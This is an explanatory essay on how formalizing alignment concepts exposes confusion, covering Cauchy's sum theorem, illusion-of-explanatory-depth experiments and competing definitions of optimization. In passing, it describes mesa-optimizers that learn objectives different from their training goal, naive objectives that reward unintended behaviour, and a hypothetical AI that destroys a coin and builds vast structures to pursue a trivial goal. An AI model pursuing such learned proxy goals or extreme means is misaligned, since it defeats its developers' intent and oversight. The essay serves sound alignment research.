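# How trying to formalize alignment concepts exposes gaps in understanding them

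## Formal definitions and the three alignment concepts examined here

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers in the area rely on informal concepts, which they explain in ordinary prose without an exact definition. Three of the most common are corrigibility, goal-directedness and optimization. Formalizing such a concept means stating it in mathematics, so that whether it applies to a fully described case no longer depends on anyone's judgement. People who attempt this often find that they were using one word for several different ideas, or had only part of an idea. Mathematicians had the same experience in the nineteenth century with the word "converge".

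### How "converge" came to have two meanings

A series of numbers converges when its running totals close in on a fixed value, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … closes in on 1. The terms of a series can also be functions of a variable x, in which case the running totals are functions too and may close in on some final function. Augustin-Louis Cauchy dealt with this case in *Cours d'analyse*, an 1821 textbook for students of the École Polytechnique in Paris. His theorem was that if every term is continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps) and the series converges, then the sum is continuous as well. As Katz (2021) points out in *A Two-Track Tour of Cauchy's Cours*, Cauchy committed himself in the textbook's introduction to the standard of rigour of geometry.

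In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel noted that the theorem has exceptions. Abel's example, which Houzel (2021) discusses in a survey of Abel's work, was the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, and the series converges at every x. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, a straight line that climbs to about 1.57 as x nears π. At π itself every term is 0, so the sum is 0, and just past π the sum is about −1.57 and starts climbing again.

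The powers x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a simpler example of the problem. Each power is continuous, but their limit is not, because it is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1. To bring xⁿ within 0.1 of its limit, n must be at least 4 at x = 0.5, 22 at x = 0.9, and 230 at x = 0.99. No single n works for every x, because for any n there is some x below 1 where xⁿ is still 0.5.

Mathematicians now use two definitions here. Write fₙ for the functions in the sequence and f for their limit.

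- Pointwise convergence: for every x and every margin ε > 0, there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence: for every margin ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x, |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N.

The two definitions differ only in where "for every x" appears. In the pointwise definition, N may depend on x, while in the uniform definition the same N must work for every x. Cauchy's theorem holds for uniform convergence but not for pointwise convergence. This is an example of a split, where one informal concept yields two or more definitions that disagree on at least one case.

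nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an article on a wiki for mathematicians, traces the fault to a single step of the proof. To show that f is continuous at x, take a small step h and bound the change in f by three parts:

|f(x+h) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x+h) − fₙ(x+h)| + |fₙ(x+h) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − f(x)|

The first and last parts become small as n grows, because the sequence converges. The middle part becomes small as h shrinks, because fₙ is continuous. Both claims are correct, but the n that makes the first part small may depend on h, and the h that makes the middle part small may depend on n, so there may be no pair of n and h that makes all three parts small at once. Uniform convergence fixes this by making n independent of h. Mathematicians later found another fix, equicontinuity, under which one h works for every n. The two conditions are not equivalent. On the whole number line, the functions x/n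 are equicontinuous but do not converge uniformly to 0, because getting within 0.1 of 0 takes an n above 10|x|.

Abel's counterexample did not by itself produce the distinction. In the same paper, Abel proved a related theorem, and Houzel shows that the proof tacitly assumes uniformity. A second attempt, in a memoir of about 1827 that Abel never published, also fell short. According to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose account Currie (1979) gives in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Abel retreated to functions that can be expanded as power series, for which the theorem was safe. Philipp von Seidel, in 1847, went back through Cauchy's proof and found the unstated condition it required. Lakatos calls the result a "proof-generated concept" in *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015). Karl Weierstrass usually gets the credit for the modern definition because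 of a paper dated 1841. But Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, argues that the paper was revised before it appeared in 1894, and puts the first verifiable trace in a lecture course of 1861.

Historians still dispute whether Cauchy made a mistake. In 1853 he restated the theorem to require that the sum of the later terms "always" become infinitely small. He argued that a series much like Abel's breaks this requirement at x = 1/n, where the remainder stays near 0.62. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's Infinitesimals, His Sum Theorem, and Foundational Paradigms*, take "always" to cover infinitely small values of x as well as ordinary ones, and on that reading the requirement amounts to uniform convergence. The 1821 wording cannot settle the separate dispute over whether Cauchy was changing the theorem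 or only clarifying it, because it doesn't specify whether N may depend on x.

### Alignment and its three concepts in plain prose

A school that pays its teachers by test results may get pupils who are good at the test and little else. Alignment researchers worry that AI systems may similarly do what people asked for rather than what they wanted, and that this could do far more damage. Writing the request in mathematics does not automatically solve the problem. Taylor et al. (2016) observe that naive attempts to specify an objective formally usually produce functions that, on inspection, reward unintended behaviour.

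Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's disposition to accept and assist human correction, including shutdown. Similarly, a corrigible learner driver in a car with dual controls lets the instructor brake, does not block the instructor's pedal, and speaks up when the steering feels wrong, though these three behaviors may not all be one property.

Goal-directedness is, roughly, the degree to which a system's behaviour or workings are aimed at a goal. A cat that finds the kitchen door shut and goes in through the window looks goal-directed, unlike a leaf that blows in through the same window. *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers, describes the property as "in need of formalization". It also distinguishes agents that represent the goal internally from agents whose learned habits merely produce the same outcome. The cat might be picturing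 its food bowl, or it might just have a habit of pushing at every opening it meets.

Optimization is, roughly, a process that pushes a system towards states ranked high by some ordering. Somebody who repacks a suitcase until the lid closes is optimizing. *Optimization*, a reference page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, says that optimization "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", where the state-space is the set of all conditions the system could be in. A ball rolling into a valley fits this description because it can start in many places and ends in one, even though it is not trying to get anywhere. Dovetail acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what optimization is "either formally or intuitively".

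### What a formal definition contains

A formal definition must specify the objects it applies to, the quantities it uses, and a condition on those quantities that each object either meets or does not. For uniform convergence, the objects are sequences of functions paired with a proposed limit, the quantity is the gap |fₙ(x) − f(x)|, and the condition is the one in the list above. Someone defining corrigibility faces the same choices, starting with whether the word applies to a computer program, to the program's behaviour, or to the program together with the people who supervise it.

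Authors usually also have desiderata in mind, which are properties that a good definition, or a system that meets it, should have. One desideratum for "converge" might be that a sequence of continuous functions never converges to a discontinuous function. Uniform convergence satisfies this desideratum. The definition of pointwise convergence does not, but it is still useful because it is easier to meet, and mathematicians use it constantly.

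One definition implies another when every object that meets the first also meets the second. Uniform convergence implies pointwise convergence, because an N that works for all x at once works for each x alone. This short argument covers infinitely many sequences. The converse is false, and a single example is enough to show it, such as the powers of x, which converge pointwise but not uniformly. They are a separating case, an example that meets one definition but not the other. Two definitions with a separating case are not equivalent. Sometimes neither definition implies the other, as with "even" and "greater than ten" for whole numbers. Showing this takes two separating cases, such as 4 and 11.

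Two definitions can agree on any number of examples without being equivalent, so the choice of test cases matters more than their number. Suppose a student compared the two kinds of convergence only on functions where x has finitely many possible values. The definitions would agree every time, because the largest of the Ns would work for every x. They can differ only when x can take infinitely many values.

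### A two-action example

Definitions in alignment draw on decision theory and on the mathematics of cause and effect. The example of a robot lawnmower with two actions, mow and wait, is enough to introduce both.

The mower's light sensor reports a clear sky on half of all mornings and a grey sky on the other half. The probability of rain is 0.1 after a clear sky and 0.6 after a grey one. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it can observe. The mower can either mow or wait after each of the two readings, so it has four policies. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. Here, mowing in dry weather has a utility of 10, mowing in the rain has −10, and waiting has 4 in any weather.

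Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Mowing is better than waiting on a clear morning, when its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, but not on a grey morning, when it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. The four policies have the following expected utilities, averaged over both kinds of morning.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Mow on clear mornings, wait on grey ones | 6 |
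| Always wait | 4 |
| Always mow | 3 |
| Mow on grey mornings, wait on clear ones | 1 |

A causal influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows showing what affects or informs what. For the mower, arrows run from the sky to the sensor reading and from the sky to the rain. Another runs from the reading to the decision, because the reading is the mower's only information. Arrows also run from the rain and the decision to the utility.

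The diagram is useful for working out what happens when somebody interferes. Suppose a child tapes cardboard over the sensor, so that it reads "grey" every day. This is an intervention, which sets a variable by hand and cuts the arrows leading into it but leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The mower, still following its best policy, now waits every morning. The cardboard doesn't affect the weather, so the chance of rain given a grey reading falls from 0.6, when the sensor works, to 0.35, the average over all days. Probabilities alone, without the arrows, don't distinguish seeing a reading from forcing one. The same operation lets a researcher ask what a system would have done if someone had pressed a stop button that nobody pressed.

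### Why confusion can last in conceptual research

A student who confuses two ideas of corrigibility can write fluent pages that slide from one to the other, with no experiment to expose the mistake as it eventually would for a chemistry student who was wrong about a compound. Researchers do run experiments on AI models, but somebody must first decide what counts as corrigible behaviour, and any confusion in that decision carries over into the measurement. A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, because people tend to rate their understanding of how something works higher before trying to explain it than after, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. An exact definition can at least turn out to be wrong, because anyone can work through its consequences and find one that nobody accepts.

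The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made removing such confusion an explicit research aim. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called this "deconfusion", meaning roughly the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and named "optimization" as a word that Soares could not yet explain safely. Soares listed Cauchy's overhaul of analysis among historical precedents, and conceded that for now people would have to judge the institute's progress mostly by abstract argument.

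## What experiments show about being made to explain or specify

Most of the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth comes from experiments on everyday devices. People rate how well they understand a zipper or a lock, write down how it works, and then rate their understanding again. There is less evidence about people who must write an exact specification, and it comes from software engineering and from psychologists who turn their theories into computer programs.

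### How psychologists measure the illusion

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University introduced the illusion in a 2002 paper, "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science". *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on memory and the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. The experimenters taught participants a 7-point scale for rating their understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
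2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, including the chain of causes that connects the steps.
4. They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

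Take the zipper. Someone can know that pulling the slider up joins the two rows of teeth without knowing why the teeth stay joined. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the slider's Y-shaped channel brings the rows together at an angle, so that each bump drops into a hollow opposite. A suitable question for the fourth step would be why a zipper with a worn slider comes apart even though every tooth is intact. (The slider no longer presses the rows together firmly enough.)

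Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, and people overestimated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, on film plots, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion in the 2002 results as absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and stories. General overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion, because it would affect film plots as much as can openers.

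Telling people in advance that they would have to explain made the fall smaller but did not remove it, according to passages from Rozenblit and Keil's paper quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015). Rozenblit and Keil also compare the effect to scientists' familiar experience of seeing a clear theory develop "gaping holes" when they try to put it on paper.

People overestimate their understanding of devices more than their knowledge of capitals or of how to cook pasta, probably in part because they have fewer chances to check it. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru either thinks of Lima or draws a blank, and someone who cooks pasta every week has practiced the steps, but few people ever have to explain how a zipper works. An explanation also has no obvious end point, because any step can be broken down further, so it is hard for people to tell in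 advance how much of it they know.

Another reason is that "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions or for an explanation of the mechanism. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a 2024 paper, suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. People also report less understanding when the wording makes clear that the question is about the mechanism.

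Part of the drop in ratings that Rozenblit and Keil found may come from participants taking "understand" in one sense at the first rating and in another at the second. Participants were trained on the scale, which should reduce this problem, though perhaps not completely. A similar confusion is possible with alignment terms, because a researcher who can say what corrigibility is for may still be unable to say what condition a corrigible system has to meet.

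### Explaining compared with listing features

Some people understand cylinder locks thoroughly, even if most do not, but there may be no one who understands corrigibility that well. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, Zeveney and Marsh (2016) looked for the illusion in people's understanding of mental disorders, for which even specialists lack good explanations.

In their first experiment, 50 people rated their understanding of devices and explained how they work, and 49 others did the same for disorders. Each person had five items, such as how a zipper works or how the different symptoms of depression develop. The overall average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03 on the 7-point scale. The drop was significant in both groups but larger for devices. The device group started with higher ratings, but after explaining, the groups no longer differed significantly. With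 only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Zeveney and Marsh suspected that people mistake what others understand for what they understand themselves. They asked participants how much they agreed that "we fully understand" each item. Agreement averaged 4.42 for devices and 3.55 for disorders, which fits the smaller illusion for disorders. People who thought society understood more also rated their own understanding higher. But this correlation was just as strong after they had tried to explain, when the illusion should have gone. It is therefore weak support for the theory. Participants rated society's understanding only after explaining, so explaining may have changed those ratings.

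If the theory is right, a term that everyone in a field seems to understand is more dangerous than one everyone admits is obscure. A newcomer who hears colleagues use "optimization" without hesitation may assume that somebody has worked out the details, and may feel that they partly understand it too.

The second experiment is more useful for judging what formalization might do, because it separated the effect of explaining a subject from that of thinking hard about it. The 100 participants rated their understanding of eight disorders, including depression, schizophrenia and anorexia. Half then explained each disorder, and the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could.

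| Task between the two ratings | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the disorder | 2.98 | 2.31 |
| List its characteristics | 2.97 | 3.02 |

The fall of 0.67 in the first group is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The paper's statistics for comparing the groups are inconsistent. The printed F value, 4.12, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, but the printed p-value is 0.002, which fits the reported effect size. Both p-values are below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

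The listing group also rules out a simpler explanation, regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones through chance alone. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, uses regression to explain part of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of most non-experts to overestimate their skills. In Zeveney and Marsh's experiment, however, both groups began with almost the same average, so regression would have lowered both averages.

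Prose about alignment concepts often consists of lists, such as the three behaviours of the corrigible learner driver. A writer could add a dozen more behaviours without having to ask how they are connected. If the results for disorders carry over to alignment concepts, the writer would feel as well informed after adding them as before.

Zeveney and Marsh measured how people rated themselves, and a lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. Some people may lower their ratings because writing an explanation felt hard, and others because they guess that the experimenter expects them to. To find out whether explaining makes people better judges of their own knowledge, an experimenter would have to compare the ratings with the quality of the explanations.

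### Abstract thinking, expertise and borrowed understanding

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla proposed in 2010 that abstract thinking, which attends to a thing's purpose and general outline instead of its parts, contributes to the illusion. A person who thinks of a lock as something that keeps a house safe has no need to think about its pins and springs, and so doesn't notice not knowing how they work.

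Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested this idea indirectly. According to earlier theory, power over others makes people think more abstractly, so it should also strengthen the illusion. In three preregistered studies with 607 people, they either gave participants a sense of power or measured how powerful they already felt. They found the illusion for devices, but power had only a small effect on it, even though it made people more overconfident in general. This could mean that abstract thinking matters less than Alter and colleagues thought, or that power does little to make people think abstractly.

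If abstract thinking does feed the illusion, we might expect to find it with terms such as "goal-directedness", which people mostly discuss in terms of purposes and outlines. In the closest experiment, described by Zeveney and Marsh, Jonathan Kominsky and Keil found in 2014 that people overestimate how well they can state differences in meaning between pairs of similar words. The overestimate was related to how many differences people expected an expert to find. Someone who feels sure of the difference between "goal-directed" and "optimizing" could test this by trying to write it down. But stating a difference between two familiar words is easier than defining either one exactly, a task that education researchers have studied more directly in mathematics classrooms.

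People may lose some confidence in their understanding without writing a full explanation. *Reflecting on Explanatory Ability* (Johnson, Murphy and Messer, 2016) proposed that briefly thinking about how well one could explain something is a quicker way to reduce overestimation. A researcher could easily do this before using a word like "corrigible" in an argument, but it cannot replace the explanation. A person who pauses to think about a zipper may realize that they don't know how it works, but they have to attempt the steps to find out that they are missing the shape of the teeth.

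Expertise does not remove the illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites studies that found it in children, novices and expert adults. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. Keil thinks science works anyway because scientists learn to use understanding they do not hold themselves. A chemist can rely on a spectrometer without being able to build one, but this is safe only while somebody knows the details. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, also treats it as a serious possibility that scientists overestimate how well they understand their own explanations, but its experimental evidence comes from ordinary people.

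An abstract reproduced in the forum post *Breaking the illusion of understanding* reports that susceptibility to the illusion is related to scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The researchers suggest that people with low scores dislike detailed explanations of products because the detail destroys their sense of understanding. Alignment researchers probably score well on such tests, so results from the general public may exaggerate how much they would overestimate their own understanding.

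Easy access to answers may make people overestimate their understanding even more. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own understanding. Zeveney and Marsh describe one comparison in which people rated how well they could explain the answers to questions that the searches had not covered. Those who had searched were still more confident than those who had not.

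*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the argument to artificial intelligence. People may believe they know whatever they could easily get by asking an AI system, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. The essay predicts that illusions of deeper understanding will increase as access to information gets easier. This is plausible, but the experiments with search engines support it only indirectly. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which might either expose a gap in the user's understanding or help the user avoid noticing one. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by having some people explain a concept before they read the chatbot's explanation, and others only read it.

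### Noticing a gap without changing one's mind

For a few years, evidence suggested that explaining might also change people's opinions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how political policies work. Afterwards, they reported less understanding of the policies and more moderate attitudes towards them. People who instead listed reasons for their preferences showed neither change. This resembles the contrast between explaining a disorder and listing its symptoms.

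The effect on attitudes has not held up. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two replication attempts and classes both as failures. In the first, published in 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio preregistered three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. Participants reported less understanding of the policies after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, even found that people took more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy.

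So the drop in felt understanding is the more robust of the two results. Someone who discovers that they cannot explain a carbon tax may still support it, perhaps because they trust its advocates or care about its aim, and that need not be irrational. Similarly, when a definition fails, alignment researchers could conclude that their intuition was sound and the mathematics was clumsy. Sometimes they will be right, but a drop in confidence does not help them tell when they are.

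### What an exact specification settles

An explanation in ordinary prose can omit a case without anyone noticing. This is less likely with a formal specification, which states in mathematical notation what software must do.

Suppose a library asks for a program that "sends a reminder to everyone with an overdue book". A programmer might record each loan as a triple (b, k, d), meaning that borrower b has book k, due back on date d. If today's date is t, the people who should get a reminder are

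R(t) = {b : there is a loan (b, k, d) with d < t}

The formula settles three points that the library's sentence left open. A book due today is not overdue, because d must be earlier than t. A borrower with five overdue books gets one reminder, because a set contains each member only once. And because the formula depends only on the loans and the date, not on earlier reminders, a borrower gets another reminder every day until the book comes back, which the library may not want.

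A careful programmer would notice each of these points while writing the formula and ask the library about it, but a less careful one would write the same formula without asking. Exact notation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a gap. But it ensures that the formula gives an answer for every loan and date, so someone else can discover the daily reminders by checking what it gives for one late book.

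In the 1990s, British Aerospace had two groups develop the same component of a security-critical system, one with a formal specification and the other without. *Formal and Informal Specifications of a Secure System Component* (Fitzgerald, Brookes and colleagues, 1994) reported the first results. In *Applying formal specification in industry*, Larsen, Fitzgerald and Brookes (1996) then compared what the two groups had produced to gauge how effective the formal methods were.

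Unlike the zipper experiments, this design lets researchers observe what engineers do, including which questions they ask the customer and which conditions they overlook, instead of relying on how well the engineers think they understand the job. The task is also realistic, since a company had to build the component, and the engineers spent much longer on it than people spend explaining a can opener.

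With only one group for each method, however, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. If formal specification made no difference, the group that used it would still do better about half the time. Five independent pairs of groups in which the formal group always did better would be more persuasive, because the probability of that happening by chance is only 1 in 32. The engineers using the less familiar method might also have taken extra care because it was new to them.

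Software engineers who find an ambiguity can also ask the customer, who either knows the answer or has the authority to choose one. Alignment researchers have no such person to ask when they find that "corrigible" could mean two things. Their colleagues can say which meaning they had in mind, but may never have considered the case where the two meanings differ.

### Computing what a verbal theory implies

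A person can also accept a formula without working out what follows from it. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (2021), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin give the example of a customer who wants as much food as possible and can buy either two 12-inch pizzas or one 18-inch pizza for the same price. They note that people on Twitter were surprised to learn that the single pizza is more food than the other two combined, and one person objected that two pizzas are more than one.

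The amount of food in an order of N pizzas, each of radius R, is NπR². Two 12-inch pizzas come to 2 × π × 6², or about 226 square inches, and one 18-inch pizza comes to π × 9², or about 254. Most people learned the formula for the area of a circle at school and would say, if asked, that they were comparing areas, but their surprise that the single pizza is larger suggests that they were counting pizzas.

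Guest and Martin separate the work into three stages: a verbal description (here "choose the order with the most food"), a specification in mathematics or similar notation, and a program that a computer can run. While writing the program, they saw that they could improve the specification. NπR² allows only one radius, so it cannot represent an order of one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza. They replaced it with the sum of πR² over all the pizzas in the order, which gives about 228 square inches for that pair. The verbal description stayed the same, so a reader who had only that description could not have told which formula they were using.

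Their rule for choosing also settles ties, which the words leave open. It selects the first order if that order has more food and otherwise selects the second, so a tie always goes to the second. For example, a 6-inch and an 8-inch pizza together have the same area as a 10-inch pizza, since 3² + 4² = 5². How the rule breaks that tie wouldn't matter to a customer, but if a definition of goal-directedness gave a verdict that depended on which option was listed first, that would be a reason to start again.

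Guest and Martin's other example is an argument on a bodybuilding forum, where somebody asked whether it was safe to train "every other day". Almost all of the 128 replies were about whether this meant 3.5 or 4 days a week. Any particular week contains three or four training days, and the average is 3.5. The participants could have ended the argument by saying whether "a week" meant a particular week or an average one.

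Both examples are illustrations rather than experiments. Guest and Martin did not compare people who wrote programs with people who didn't, and nobody counted how many Twitter users got the pizza question wrong. The arithmetic does show that a person can accept every part of a theory and still expect the wrong result. Asking people to rate how well they understand the formula would not necessarily expose this mistake, because the formula may be clear to them and the mistake appears only when someone puts in the numbers.

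Other psychologists have made similar recommendations for their own field. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that simple verbal theories give psychologists an unjustified feeling that they understand complicated behaviour. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends exposing such illusions through formal modelling and preregistration, in which researchers commit to their predictions before seeing the data. Heck also points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete. On this view, finding a gap in a theory is ordinary, and a scientist who expects gaps is not under an illusion.

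A program can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. Guest and Martin acknowledge that some customers might prefer crust, or want pizzas that are easy to share. Crust runs around the edge, so the two 12-inch pizzas are the better order for someone who wants crust, with about 75 inches of it compared with about 57 on the 18-inch pizza. "More pizza" can therefore mean more area or more crust, and the two definitions give different answers for the pizzeria's offer.

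The customer can settle the matter by saying which they would rather eat, but alignment researchers must first decide what corresponds to the pizza in their problem before they can compute anything.

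## Deciding what kind of thing is being defined: optimization

Someone who wants to define optimization must first decide what the word describes. When a person repacks a suitcase until the lid closes, the optimization could lie in the outcome, because the lid would be unlikely to close if the clothes went in at random. It could lie in the path from a heap of clothes to a closed suitcase, which leads to the same end even if a child pulls out a shoe halfway. Or it could lie in the packer's procedure of trying an arrangement, checking the lid and trying another. Because all three are present, people can talk about optimization here without choosing among them, but a formal definition has to start with that choice, and alignment researchers have chosen differently.

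### Outcomes: Yudkowsky's measure in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose the outcome. The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post, needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better. It also needs a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome x is

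OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose a process produces one of the best 4 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The chance of doing that well at random is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and 256 is 2⁸, so the score is 8 bits. Halving the number of target outcomes adds one bit, so hitting the single best outcome scores 10 bits.

The score depends on how rare good outcomes are, which is not the same as how hard they are to reach. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be equal. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code could produce either string. In the second, the digits must encode a pleasant song, which is much harder but scores less because more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for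 someone who could only try strings at random, and that capturing human impressions of difficulty requires a more complicated measure built on this one.

Another reader's example is more worrying for safety. An AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next flip can score at most about one bit. It would still score one bit even if it vaporized the coin and built a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin was gone.

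The measure also doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a LessWrong post, gives a case with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and the other gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores lower on the measure. The middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 and the worst scores 0.

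Choosing the baseline is difficult too. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an earlier post in the same series, one reader objected that nothing would be an optimizer to an observer who knew everything, because no outcome would be surprising. Alex Altair, who runs the Dovetail research group, answered that the baseline should be what the observer would expect if no optimization were going on, whatever the observer actually knows. Those expectations still have to be worked out. Another commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out such default probabilities is most of the work in developing a theory of optimization.

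### Paths: Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. This definition needs no baseline. It applies to the whole system, which in the case of a construction project includes the builders, the bricks and the building site. Taking down a wall at night would be a perturbation, and the system corrects it when the builders put the wall back the next day.

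Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, moving a guess downhill on a function step by step. The function is (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2, and each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from the current guess. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and rises towards 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if somebody changed their data mid-run.

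Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but the true basin is smaller. A guess that starts at −1 ends at minus the square root of 2. A guess that starts at 0 never moves, and one that starts at 30 overshoots by more with each step. The program still meets the definition, which requires only that the basin be larger than the target set.

Billiard balls do not form an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all stop. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and grades systems partly by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they survive. A ball alone in a valley reaches the bottom unless a barrier blocks it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. It also makes the system easier to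 retarget, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball uphill instead.

Flint's definition is unfinished by the standard for formality set out earlier. It has no threshold for how small the target set must be compared with the basin, so borderline cases still depend on judgement.

### Algorithms: search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a third definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Suppose two chess programs play identical moves in every position, but one searches through continuations while the other looks up each move in an enormous table. Only the first is an optimizer by this definition, and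 someone who saw only their moves could not tell which one it was.

The definition suits a worry about machine learning, that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training is already a search, because the training algorithm looks for settings that perform well on the objective its programmers chose, but the finished network usually just applies learned rules of thumb. To show how the two objectives could differ, they imagine an AI trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

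They also offer a toy model of when training would produce search. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can contribute x bits of its own whenever it runs, and what remains is spread over the N kinds. The total for each is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 100 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², the best x is 1 with two kinds of situation and 5 with ten. With twenty or more, it is 10, the largest value possible because f(10) uses all of P. In this model, more varied training therefore favours search, although Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model's assumptions are questionable.

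They also concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. The phrase "explicitly represented" is hard to apply to a neural network, where an objective could be spread over millions of numbers.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that this definition covers only one of the two things people mean by "optimizer". Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a selection process as one that can try out any of its options, get feedback on each, and output the best, so that only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one flight, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

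The distinction also affects measurement. A selection process has options that can be counted, so a researcher can compare its choice with a random one. To measure the missile's optimization in bits, the researcher would have to decide where else it could have gone.

Demski classifies thermostats and plants as controllers that don't need to search. A chess program is both a controller and a search process, because it must win an actual game move by move and it searches to choose each move. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it like this, but Demski suspects that systems start to resemble agents before they contain a search.

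Demski could not find an exact line between selection and control. One possible distinction was that selection is optimization done in advance, where only the end result counts, while control has to perform well throughout. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it selects among organisms while they live and compete. Demski also considered whether the two words describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system, and finished the post "still somewhat confused".

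### Dovetail's orderings and their critics

Dovetail tries to assume as little as possible. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of its wiki, defines optimization using two orderings, one that ranks a system's states and one that orders moments in time. A system optimizes when its state moves up the first ordering as time passes. Nothing in the system has to want the higher states, and the definition involves no probabilities or utilities. Dovetail hopes that theorems with fewer assumptions will apply to more real systems.

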